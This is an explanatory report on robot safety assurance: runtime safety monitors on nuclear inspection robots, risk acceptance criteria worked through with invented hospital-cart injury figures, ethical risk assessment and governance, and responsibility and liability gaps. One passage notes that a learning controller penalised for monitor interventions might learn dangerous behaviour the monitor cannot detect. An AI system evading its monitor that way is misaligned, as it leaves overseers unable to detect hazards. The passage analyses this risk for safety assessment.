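This approach would suit a modular robot quite well. A module's certificate could guarantee a stop within one metre if no unit is more than two steps from the brain unit. But the makers have to agree on a common vocabulary and foresee the kinds of machine that will connect. The tractor can also stay parked during the check, whereas robots that join up while moving have much less time and may need a safe way to refuse the connection.

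### Two nuclear inspection robots

Two studies from 2025 applied these ideas to robots that inspect nuclear sites. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) put a monitor on a four-wheeled commercial robot. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that connects a robot's programs. An ordinary navigation program drove the robot, and a separate safety program had one rule, to stop the robot immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. If the safety program requested a stop, a small program between the two replaced every driving command with zero speed.

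The team used a model checker to prove that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers the robot as stopped. The model checker couldn't express time limits, so the rule's "immediately" became "eventually", and a stop an hour later would satisfy the proof. The program also registers the robot as stopped as soon as it sends the stop command, without measuring the wheels. The proof covers the program's decisions, and other evidence has to show that the robot physically stops. A second proof showed that a stop request always overrides the driving commands in a model of the small program in between.

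In a test in a simulated nuclear store, the robot visited three inspection points and returned. The safety program intervened so often that the team adjusted the navigation program, but the safety program still intervened several times. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time, though they do not say how many times they tried. The safety and navigation programs shared a laser scanner and a computer, so a single fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should separate them.

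With the hospital cart's reaction time and its braking on a dry floor, a robot could stop within five centimetres only if it were moving at about 0.17 metres per second or less.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on keeping the safety case up to date. Its framework covers design, operation and later changes. Each claim in the safety case can carry labels, such as the monitor that checks it in service or the cost of replacing its evidence. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After an update, software can help engineers with the claim-by-claim test of sameness. They sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and collect new evidence where they need it.

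So far, the team has carried out only the design phase, on a model of an imagined robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a second. Model checkers confirmed, among other things, that this controller can't get stuck. When the engineers change a property they want to check, a software tool repeats the check and redraws that part of the safety case, but they still add the labels by hand. The team leaves the monitors for operation and the treatment of learning components to future work.

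A person still has to read the formulas the tool checks, because they may not match their descriptions. One is described as showing that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode, but it requires only that, at some point, the robot is in the slower mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that reacted to one warning and ignored the next would pass. A separate check with another tool does link each reading to the right speed command, so the gap may be harmless in this case.

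### Does a monitor make it unnecessary to validate the rest?

Benjumea and colleagues argue that a verified, independent monitor can preserve critical safety properties even if the components it supervises are unpredictable. If that were true in general, assessors could approve the monitor once and ignore every later change to the rest of the robot. This would be especially useful for learning systems, which are hard to validate directly.

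No real monitor is perfect, however, and how often it has to act depends on the controller it supervises. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous approach in 10,000. If the controller causes such an approach once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one about every 10 million hours. If an update makes the controller cause one every hour, the monitor misses one about every 10,000 hours, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed. An assessor should therefore ask about frequent interventions like those in the Safe-ROS simulation. If training penalises interventions, a learning controller might also learn dangerous behaviour that the monitor can't detect. The adaptive part therefore still needs some validation, if only to show how often it relies on the monitor.

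Even a monitor that never malfunctions can prevent only hazards it can observe. A laser scanner can detect a wall, but not that the cart is carrying the wrong medicine. If the monitor and the navigation program share a scanner that misses glass doors, both will miss them.

The monitor also needs time to act. For a slow wheeled robot with a clear view, the stopping formula gives the distance at which the monitor must intervene. But a module like those Yu and colleagues built can jump 37 centimetres, which keeps it in the air for roughly half a second, and no command can stop it then. The monitor would have to check the landing area before the jump and assume that nobody will step into it.

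Stopping a robot helps only if the robot is safe once stopped. A robot that changes shape must be safe to stop in every shape, including those it passes through while rearranging itself. A module that loses power halfway up a stack could fall. A designer could forbid any rearrangement that passes through a shape in which the robot can't stop safely, or keep people away until the rearrangement is complete. Balancing humanoids have the same problem in their ordinary posture. Stopping isn't always enough for wheeled robots either. The imagined nuclear robot halts where the radiation is highest, and somebody then has to retrieve it. Benjumea and colleagues themselves note that a robot may stop near a hazard.

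The case for relying mainly on a monitor is therefore strongest for a single slow, stable, wheeled robot that operates in a mapped area and whose main hazard is collision. Many inspection robots come close to this, and Benjumea and colleagues recommend their architecture for bounded, structured surroundings.

A swarm also needs to be monitored as a group, because each robot's own monitor may detect no fault. In the hospital corridor, three carts stopped for a nurse and together blocked a bed. Monitors on the individual carts would have caused that blockage, because they are designed to make the carts stop.

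Sometimes a designer can replace a rule about the group with one that each robot can check alone. In the Bristol cloakroom, the red zone by the fire exit stays clear if each robot knows where it is and keeps out, however many robots there are. The amber zone around it may hold only one robot, so a robot at its edge has to know whether another is already inside. It could ask its neighbours by radio, but one of their radios may be broken. A camera above the exit could count the robots instead, but the swarm would then depend on a central device that needs its own safety case.

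## Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Somebody has to choose the limits that a monitor enforces on a robot. Somebody also has to decide what "acceptably safe" means in the claim at the top of a safety case. Engineers can try to measure how safe a robot is, for instance by estimating how many people it will injure in a year. Whether that number is acceptable is a value judgement, which more testing can't settle. If trials show that a hospital's carts will injure about 20 people a year, further trials will make the estimate more precise, but people can still disagree about whether 20 is too many.

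They can also disagree about who may be hurt. Suppose that staff at a large hospital move all the linen and medicine on hand-pushed trolleys, and the hospital is thinking of replacing the trolleys with robot carts. These invented figures count minor injuries in a year:

| People at risk | Trolleys | Robot carts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 staff | 36 | 8 |
| 20,000 patients and visitors | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

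The carts halve total injuries, mainly because staff no longer strain their backs pushing, but they triple injuries among passers-by.

### Four criteria for the same carts

In Britain, the usual criterion is that a risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose that halving the carts' speed during visiting hours would prevent six injuries a year and cost £3,000 in lost time, or £500 per injury. The hospital could hardly call that grossly disproportionate, so the carts don't meet the criterion until it slows them down. Sending an attendant with every cart might prevent four more injuries for £400,000, or £100,000 per minor injury, which the hospital could probably refuse to spend.

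ALARP also has an upper limit on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an annual risk of death is generally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The tenfold difference reflects a view about fairness and could not have come from an experiment.

GAMAB, a French railway criterion, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. The carts pass because they cause 20 injuries a year, compared with 40 under the existing system. They would fail if the hospital compared them with powered trolleys that injure 15 people a year, so the result can depend on who picks the comparison. The cart's safety case used a similar criterion when it defined "acceptably safe" as no more dangerous than a porter with a trolley, but it didn't specify who was at risk.

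*Minimum endogenous mortality*, a criterion from German railway engineering, limits the risk to each individual. It is based on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, which is taken as 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A new system may add at most 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, a twentieth of that rate, and the matching limit for minor injuries is 10⁻³. The carts injure 12 of 20,000 passers-by, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the limit. They also injure 8 of 200 staff, or 4 × 10⁻², which is 40 times the limit. The trolleys were far worse for staff, but the criterion does not depend on what a new system replaces.

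A *positive risk balance* means that the new system causes less harm in total than people doing the same job. A German government commission adopted this criterion for automated driving in 2017. The carts pass if every injury counts equally. But someone might argue that an injury to a patient should count for more, because patients aren't paid to be in the corridor and can't easily avoid it. If each injury to a passer-by counts w times as much as an injury to a member of staff, the totals are

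trolleys: 36 + 4w

carts: 8 + 12w

The carts do more harm than the trolleys if w is above 3.5. The injury records don't contain a value for w, but simply adding up the injuries amounts to setting it to 1.

Based on the same injury figures, the carts therefore pass two criteria, fail ALARP until the hospital slows them down, and fail minimum endogenous mortality because of the risk to staff, the group they help most.

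### Moving a risk to someone else

Lowering total risk may not be enough to justify deploying a robot. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that if a system shifts risk from some people to others, its makers must explicitly justify the transfer, even if overall risk falls. They imagine a self-driving car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid a collision. Smaller people would then bear a disproportionate share of the risk. Compulsory vaccination similarly reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people.

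A design can transfer risk in ways that are hard to notice. An autonomous car that keeps closer to a small car than to a lorry drives as many people do and protects its own passengers, but it puts the small car's occupants at greater risk than the lorry's. Menon and Alexander think the public may judge such a choice more strictly than a human driver's, because an engineer makes it calmly in advance while a driver has a fraction of a second to decide.

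Another difficulty is that the people exposed to a risk haven't necessarily consented to it, and often don't know what rules the machine follows. Menon and Alexander suggest that in some fields, such as cars, certification should include an explanation of the system's ethical behaviour. That would inform people without giving them a choice. A hospital porter can complain to a manager or a union, or look for another job, but a patient on the way to an X-ray can't sensibly refuse to enter the corridor. Posting a notice about robots at the hospital entrance would therefore not amount to obtaining the patient's consent.

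Menon and Alexander also describe several "risk profiles", or ways to divide the effort of reducing risk. They apply these profiles to the separate risks of one system, but the profiles can also be used to compare groups of people. *Fairness in improvement* aims for a similar reduction in every risk. The carts violate it because they make staff safer but put passers-by at greater risk. To satisfy it, the hospital would have to bring injuries among passers-by below the original four.

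*Fairness in outcome* aims for a similar level of risk everywhere, so the greatest risk gets attention first. Identifying that risk requires deciding what to count. Per person, staff are still at much greater risk than passers-by, and on that measure this profile would support the transfer. By number of injuries, passers-by come first, with 12 against 8.

A *long-term risk benefit* profile allows more risk now if doing so will save lives later. Developers who release robots in stages often need this kind of argument. Menon and Alexander would use this profile only to refine another one, and they want its use justified openly in the safety case, since the risk may not be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) in the short term.

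### Looking for harms other than injuries

The injury table omits some effects of the carts, such as porters losing their jobs or the carts' cameras filming patients in their nightclothes. The British standard BS 8611:2023 gives guidance on finding such effects through an ethical risk assessment, a structured search for psychological, social and environmental harms as well as physical ones.

The standard, as quoted by Winfield and colleagues, defines an ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental ..." and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. It lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, grouped as societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. It suggests ways to reduce each risk and to check that the measures work.

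In their worked example, small ground robots wait on every floor or street corner. Local communities own them. A resident can call one to fetch a pastry or carry something to a neighbour, and on longer journeys the robots pass items on to each other. The assessment lists ten risks, including these seven:

| Risk | Rating | Proposed remedy | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities don't trust the swarm | High | Communities help design, own and control it | Political |
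| Richer areas get robots and poorer ones don't | High | Government investment or subsidies | Political |
| Collisions and blocked routes | Medium | Small, visible, audible robots that avoid gathering | Engineering |
| Robots collect sensitive information | Medium | Process data on board and delete it regularly | Engineering |
| People use robots to carry drugs | Medium | Identify senders and let authorities check parcels at random | Mostly political |
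| Delivery workers lose jobs | Medium | Use robots for unmet needs and let people ask for a human | Political |
| Robots bring things nobody agreed to receive | Low | Ask first, limit deliveries and show the contents | Both |

The last column sorts the remedies by whether a design team could carry them out alone. The team could program the robots to keep apart, but it has no authority to subsidise robots in poor districts. Both risks rated high need political remedies, and these remedies may conflict. Winfield and colleagues note that providing robots in every community may require a centralised service instead of the community ownership they proposed as a remedy for distrust. Random parcel checks would also give the authorities access to people's private deliveries.

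The ratings are estimates of likelihood only, although the standard's definition of ethical risk also includes severity. A risk rated "high" is therefore not necessarily the worst. The people deciding could care more about a collision with a toddler than about unequal access, even if the collision is less likely.

Winfield and colleagues assess three other imagined swarms, for firefighting, water pollution and cancer treatment. Across all four assessments, they rate seven risks as high. Only one of these is that the swarm physically injures someone in its intended use, so a certifier who looked only at physical safety would miss most of the risks they identified. They rate unequal access as a high risk in three of the four assessments.

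Winfield and colleagues call the exercise subjective and think a mixture of technical and non-technical people does it best. They cite two earlier assessments under BS 8611, one of robot toys and one of a hospital disinfection robot. According to the toy study, the process can lead a team to reject a function as too risky but isn't guaranteed to find every risk.

### Giving outsiders the power to refuse

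An assessment can list political choices without giving anyone the authority to make them. Winfield and colleagues address this with a governance process that runs from the first idea for the robots to their recycling.

The enterprise proposing a swarm first presents the concept to a group of stakeholders. These might include the enterprise's own engineers and managers, as well as community representatives, council officers, lawyers, regulators and environmental groups. They consider whether the swarm would be ethical and beneficial, and whether it could in principle comply with the law. The group can reject the concept before anyone writes a specification.

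If the concept goes ahead, the designers write the requirements in consultation with the stakeholders, and a joint team carries out the ethical risk assessment. After design and testing, the two sides review the assessment. They check that the designers acted on it, look for new risks in details such as materials, and confirm that the design still offers the promised benefits. They can require design changes, followed by new tests. Stakeholders also oversee manufacture and installation, and the swarm's operators learn both the controls and the values behind the design.

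Once the swarm is working, a governance board takes over. It includes the main stakeholder groups, the leader of the operating team and at least one independent expert, who chairs it. The board can see the swarm's operating data and require changes. It supervises closely during a probationary period, less closely once unexpected behaviour becomes rare enough, and closely again after a serious accident.

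A board could require the hospital carts to run at the slower speed during visiting hours without the maker's agreement. It could also consider all of the carts' effects, including those on visitors' safety and porters' jobs. But its power would have to come from a contract or a law, because a board that the company could dismiss would only be advisory.

The choice of stakeholders is another weak point. For the courier swarm, Winfield and colleagues list local communities, city councils, local shops and delivery companies. They omit couriers, even though they rate the effect on employment as a medium risk. A delivery company might welcome the savings from replacing its couriers with robots.

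### An ethical argument in the form of a safety case

Some researchers want a robot's makers to argue that it is ethically acceptable, just as they argue that it is safe. Menon and Alexander proposed a separate "ethics case", which would argue that a system's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its context and refer to the safety case where the two overlap. They later turned the idea into a process for self-driving cars in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*.

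*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents a more detailed template, known as PRAISE, which uses the same notation as a safety case. Its top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable, defined as meaning that the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The claim rests on four principles taken from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, and respect for human autonomy. Transparency supports all four, because people need the relevant information to check the argument.

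Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imagined robotaxi service. For the hospital carts, it would work like this:

1. The team lists the benefits to each group, with evidence of how likely and how important they are. Patients may get their medicine sooner, staff suffer fewer injuries, and the maker earns money.
2. It lists the risks that remain for each group, including loss of privacy and of jobs.
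3. It lists the ways in which the carts restrict people's control over their lives. It asks, for example, whether people can refuse to deal with a cart, and whether they can stop one that malfunctions.
4. It looks for unfair combinations. No group may bear only risk, no group that bears risk for little benefit may go uncompensated, and nobody may lose too much control.
5. It checks whether the carts entrench existing inequalities. Blind patients, for instance, may find a quiet cart harder to avoid than a porter who speaks to them.
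6. The team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss the whole distribution and adjust it until everyone can accept it without an unpalatable compromise.

The discussion in the last step follows a method called *reflective equilibrium*, most closely associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Participants repeatedly compare their intuitions about the case with ethical principles and practical facts such as costs, and change whatever doesn't fit. In the robotaxi example, they might agree to the service only if the council publishes air-quality data and human taxi drivers get retraining.

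Justice comes directly below the top claim, so a large total benefit can't by itself make up for an unfair distribution. Porter and colleagues assume that a system is unacceptable if the team can't remove the unfair combinations in step 4. The carts could fail here despite halving the injuries, because visitors face more risk and may gain little. The hospital would have to find a benefit for visitors, reduce their risk or compensate them.

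The definition refers to *reasonable* rejection, so a visitor who simply dislikes robots doesn't have a veto. This makes agreement possible, but someone has to decide which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to have adequate representation, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept.

### Does the argument reveal the choices or disguise them?

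Supporters of such arguments point out that developers make these value judgements anyway. An engineer who sets the cart's speed has already traded patients' safety against delivery times, usually without writing it down. Once developers write down that visitors bear more risk so that staff can bear less, a visitor or a journalist can dispute that choice. Porter and colleagues also think people without specialist knowledge can follow the format, which seems optimistic for a large diagram but reasonable for a small one.

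Sceptics worry that a diagram of an ethical argument can make a contested choice look like a finding. The claim "the distribution of risk is equitable" appears in the same kind of box as "the cart stops within one metre", although trials can refute only the claim about stopping. Sceptics also worry that the developer may choose who takes part and can leave out the people most likely to object. The Nimrod safety case left out the aircraft's operators, and an ethical argument could likewise leave out the people it is supposed to protect.

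Porter and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They warn that step 6 could become a forum for the participants with "the most powerful voices and the deepest pockets", and that a developer who draws the boundary too narrowly could overlook serious harm. They leave open whether the argument should cover the miners who dig up a robot's raw materials, or future generations. They also have no agreed way to measure many of the benefits and harms. They answer the first worry by saying that the template supports human judgement rather than replacing it. That fairly describes their intention, but a company could still present the finished diagram as proof.

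They also respond to Munn's broader criticism that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering practice, and toothless. They answer that their template defines its terms and has a place for trade-offs, and they predict that it will gain force as regulators take up ethical requirements. In *4.2.2. Consideration of ethical issues*, an entry in the University of York's online guidance, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy tells developers to show that they have addressed all relevant ethical issues, but gives the practical guidance for doing so as "To be determined".

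The best evidence of how the method works in practice comes from *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023), which applied the template to Dora. Dora is software that phones patients after cataract surgery and decides who needs to speak to a clinician. Twelve British health service trusts had commissioned the software. In one review of 742 completed calls, 60% of the patients no longer needed an appointment.

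The exercise drew attention to risks to clinicians, which had received less consideration than risks to patients, hospitals and the developer. If Dora handles the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner, and trainees may lose practice. Clinicians could also be blamed for Dora's mistakes, even though their hospital decides whether to use it. The participants suggested clearer rules on responsibility and the option of a call from a human for patients who need one. This supports the claim that the method reveals neglected issues.

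The same study also partly supports the sceptics. Kaas and colleagues held the four workshops among themselves, and three of the six worked for Dora's developer. They planned to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later. They found no clearly unfair combination of roles, but this conclusion depended on assuming that the limits on people's control were not "undue", a term they had yet to define for healthcare. Dora was already in routine use, so the workshops could suggest improvements but didn't decide whether to introduce it.

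Adoption elsewhere seems limited. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* calls the template a possible "gold standard" and uses Dora as its example of the method. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes a newer template for whole-system safety cases, the BIG Argument, which builds on PRAISE. This may spread the idea, but it isn't evidence that the method improves decisions about robots.

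A hospital could reduce the problem of hand-picked participants by letting each group choose its own representatives. The porters' union could send a porter, and a patients' council could send a patient. Visitors would be harder to represent, because they have no organisation and many will use the corridor only once.

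## Who answers for harm done by a certified robot

A robot may hurt someone even after a hospital and the people it serves have carefully weighed the risk. The injured person may want an explanation, an apology, compensation, or to see somebody punished. Different people may have to answer each of these demands, or nobody may.

In this invented case, it is hard to say who is responsible. The hospital runs ten carts as a swarm, with no central planner. The maker holds a certificate for groups of up to ten, though no current standard would support one. Each cart may learn where to wait between jobs, provided it drives no faster than 0.8 metres per second and stops within a metre. Most jobs start near the lifts, so the carts learn to wait there and to move up when a neighbour does. One afternoon they form a tight row across the lobby. A visitor steps through a gap, and the next cart moves up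 behind her and stops in time. When she steps back, she falls over it and breaks her hip.

Every cart kept within its limits. Nobody programmed the row, and neither the maker's tests nor the hospital's hazard workshop had predicted it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome, which is not enough by itself to deserve blame. The carts contributed, and so did the engineers who chose the learning method, the manager who bought ten carts and the architect who designed a narrow lobby.

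*Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a position. For example, the maker has to look for hazards, and the hospital has to supervise its equipment. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) call such duties prospective responsibility, as opposed to retrospective responsibility for something that has already happened.

In most of the debate, *moral responsibility* is what makes a person deserve blame or praise. *Legal responsibility* means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay. Porter and colleagues point out that criminal liability is closer to moral fault than is civil liability, which can exist without fault.

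A person or organisation can have one kind of responsibility without another. A bystander who saw the carts closing in and said nothing may deserve some blame, but an English court would not normally make him pay. A hospital may have to pay for a porter's carelessness even if its managers did nothing wrong.

### The argument for a gap

A *responsibility gap* is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for moral blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea for machines that learn. The argument goes like this:

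1. People deserve blame for harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could know what it would do.
2. If a machine keeps learning in service, neither its maker nor its operator has that control or knowledge.
3. The machine itself can't deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harm such machines cause.

For ordinary machines, Matthias divides responsibility according to the operating manual, which gives the operator control over the machine by describing what it will do. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, if a candle burns down a house because its owner left it near a curtain, the owner is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

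A learning machine doesn't fit this division because no manual can describe what it will learn. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. He adds that a machine must make errors to learn by trial and error, so its maker can't remove them all before release.

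Sparrow (2007) defends the third premise in *Killer Robots*, a discussion of autonomous weapons. He argues that blaming someone makes sense only if punishing them does, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its body might satisfy our desire for revenge, but it wouldn't be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. If robots could suffer that way, losing them in battle would be as bad as losing soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of building them.

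Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so weapons that typically leave nobody responsible are unethical. Matthias thinks society can't realistically do without learning machines and must adapt its morality and laws. He also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. A robot accident in a hospital is closer to this case than to a death in war, although a broken hip matters more than a lost vehicle.

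### What the maker knew before release

The second premise is the easiest to attack, because people who release an unpredictable machine usually know that it is unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a car company's manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough.

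The maker of the carts also knew something about the size of the risk, though it had no way to predict the row in the lobby. Suppose it had run a group of ten for 1,000 hours without an injury. By the rule of 3/T, the rate could still be as high as three injuries per 1,000 hours. The maker would then have known that its tests hadn't ruled out about 13 injuries a year at a hospital that runs the group for 12 hours a day.

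Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it doesn't guarantee what a particular machine will do. But we don't normally require such a guarantee before blaming someone for taking a risk. For example, we blame a driver for speeding past a school even though the driver doesn't know whether a child will run into the road.

Sparrow considers a similar objection, that an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into battle accepts the risk that it will go wrong, as with artillery shells that may miss their target. He replies that an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and that the more the weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. But he grants that the artillery comparison may be close enough if "autonomy" means only that nobody can always predict what the weapon will do. A delivery cart seems to be autonomous only in this sense, so his reply does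 little to excuse its maker.

On this objection, the maker is blamed for deciding to release the carts rather than for the injury, and that decision may have been careful. If the maker tested widely, released the carts in stages and watched how groups behaved, and if the carts halve total injuries, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. But a maker that released them after a week in an empty warehouse can't excuse itself by saying that nobody foresaw the row. Porter and colleagues and Burton and colleagues both stress that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

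Burton and colleagues accept that there is a responsibility gap and try to narrow it during design. They trace part of it to the semantic gap, since makers can hardly control behaviour they can't fully specify. They propose that a mixed team with no stake in the answer use reflective equilibrium to decide what the machine should do in borderline situations found by simulation, such as whether a driverless car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. This gives the maker more control over the specified behaviour, so holding the maker responsible is fairer. They acknowledge that the method doesn't address causes of the gap that arise after design. It would have helped the visitor only if a simulated swarm had learned to form the row.

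### When the fault belongs to an organisation

The argument also depends on whether any one person had enough control, which is often the wrong test in engineering. One employee may have chosen the learning method, another cut the test budget, and a third ignored a nurse's complaint about crowded carts. Each may have a reasonable excuse even though together they made the accident likely. Political theorists called this the *problem of many hands* long before robots could learn.

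Some philosophers hold the organisation itself responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. A robot maker with a safety department and a release procedure plausibly meets these conditions. The objection is that a company can't feel guilt or go to prison, so blaming it gives people only part of what they want from blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think companies and bureaucracies create responsibility gaps even without AI, and that AI makes those gaps worse.

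### Four gaps that people confuse

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, much of the debate is confused because "responsibility" means several things. They distinguish four gaps, each of which could arise in the hospital lobby:

| Gap | What is missing | In the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their choices and actions to others | The engineers can't tell the visitor why the carts formed a row |
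| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A public hospital left the important choices to a private company |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | Nobody thought it was their job to watch the group |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. The other gaps can exist without it, and they need different remedies. If the hospital had put one person in charge of watching how the carts behave as a group, it would have closed the gap in active responsibility. That person might have noticed the row weeks earlier and prevented the accident.

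Better explanations don't close the gap in culpability, because engineers may work out after the accident why the carts formed a row even if nobody could have known beforehand. Compensation doesn't necessarily close it either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may simply pay, and that liability law doesn't punish risky behaviour that causes no provable harm.

### People who deny the gap or accept it

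Kiener thinks in *AI and Responsibility* that harm by AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He defines responsibility as answerability, the duty to explain oneself to the person harmed. On his view, a person is answerable for harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but we would think badly of him if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care. Kiener also considers the case of an autonomous lorry that kills someone, where many people played a part, including software engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users.

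This convincingly explains what the visitor is owed, which the hospital and the maker could provide without admitting fault. But it replaces blame in the first premise with a weaker kind of responsibility, so it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. It is also debatable whether a tester who missed the row caused the injury. With so many people answerable, each may leave the explaining to the others. Kiener himself sees dealing with so many responsible people in practice as the real challenge.

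Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but think we can tolerate some of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare robots to bridges. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same from robots if the robots reduce total risk, keep the risk to each individual low, and fail as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. But they object that engineers know what reasonable care means for bridges, while nobody yet knows what it means for AI, and that letting experts set the threshold would let the profession judge itself.

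Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, and leaving such a choice to a machine could spare them a heavy burden. This argument is most plausible for decisions like rationing scarce treatment. It doesn't help the hospital, because letting the carts block the lobby wasn't a tragic choice.

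### The liability gap

The injured visitor may never find anyone to blame, but she still has to pay for her care. Burton and colleagues use the term *liability gap* for the risk that the victim bears the loss because the usual conditions for compensation aren't met. They explain it using English law.

If a porter carelessly hits a visitor with a trolley, the visitor can sue the hospital, even if the hospital chose and trained the porter well. This is *vicarious liability*, under which an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. An autonomous cart isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong for which the hospital would be vicariously liable. The visitor would have to prove that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, maintaining or supervising the cart, which will rarely be possible if the hospital followed the maker's instructions.

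Someone harmed by a robot may be unable to win compensation by suing its maker, according to Burton and colleagues. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented an older European directive, a victim needn't prove fault but must prove that the product was defective. The maker can escape liability if the defect arose after the sale, or if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover it. Software was unlikely to count as a product unless it came on a physical medium. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must also prove that the maker was at fault.

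The hospital therefore has a legal incentive to replace porters with carts even if the carts are more dangerous. Burton and colleagues want the law to be "tech neutral", so that it neither encourages nor discourages a new technology that is as risky as the old one. They propose a statute that treats an autonomous system as a person only to make its user liable for the harm it does. They reject full legal personhood, which would let robots own property and sue people.

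The proposal works well for a single cart that runs over someone's foot, since a court can ask whether a porter who did the same would have been careless. It is harder to apply to the row of carts in the lobby. A porter who stops a trolley behind someone isn't careless, so no individual cart fails the test. But a team of ten porters who built a wall of trolleys across the lobby would have been careless, because they could have seen what they were doing. Legislators would therefore have to specify in the statute whether courts should compare each cart with a porter or the whole swarm with a team.

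### What a certificate does to blame

Burton and colleagues write that compliance with minimum standards generally counts as evidence that a maker wasn't negligent, and that a product that meets the relevant safety rules is difficult to call defective. This seems fair if the standard covered the hazard. The certificate for the carts covered speed and stopping distance, so it isn't evidence of whether the maker took enough care over how the carts gather.

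Certification does not fully protect against liability. Burton and colleagues stress that a regulator's approval doesn't rule out a claim for damages, and cite *Wyeth v. Levine*, a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patient's claim over a drug with a federally approved label. Approval determines whether a product may be sold, and the question of who pays when it hurts somebody is a separate matter of liability.

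The certificate is even weaker evidence about a robot that has learned since approval, because the robot may no longer behave as it did when the certifier tested it. Porter and colleagues point out that after an accident it may be hard to tell whether the design or the learning was at fault. If a hospital's carts have learned from its visitors, the maker will prefer to blame that learning rather than the design.

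A certificate can also shift blame to the operator, because it normally comes with conditions of use, and anyone who breaks one takes on much of the responsibility. Sparrow argues similarly that if a manufacturer has disclosed that a weapon may attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. This is reasonable if the operator can act on the warning. But if the carts' manual requires staff to "supervise the group at all times", the maker has assigned a porter a task that nobody can do while also pushing beds.

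The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Her 2019 article of that name describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

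### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car was experimental and had no certificate for its automated driving, but the case shows how official bodies divide responsibility between a person and a company.

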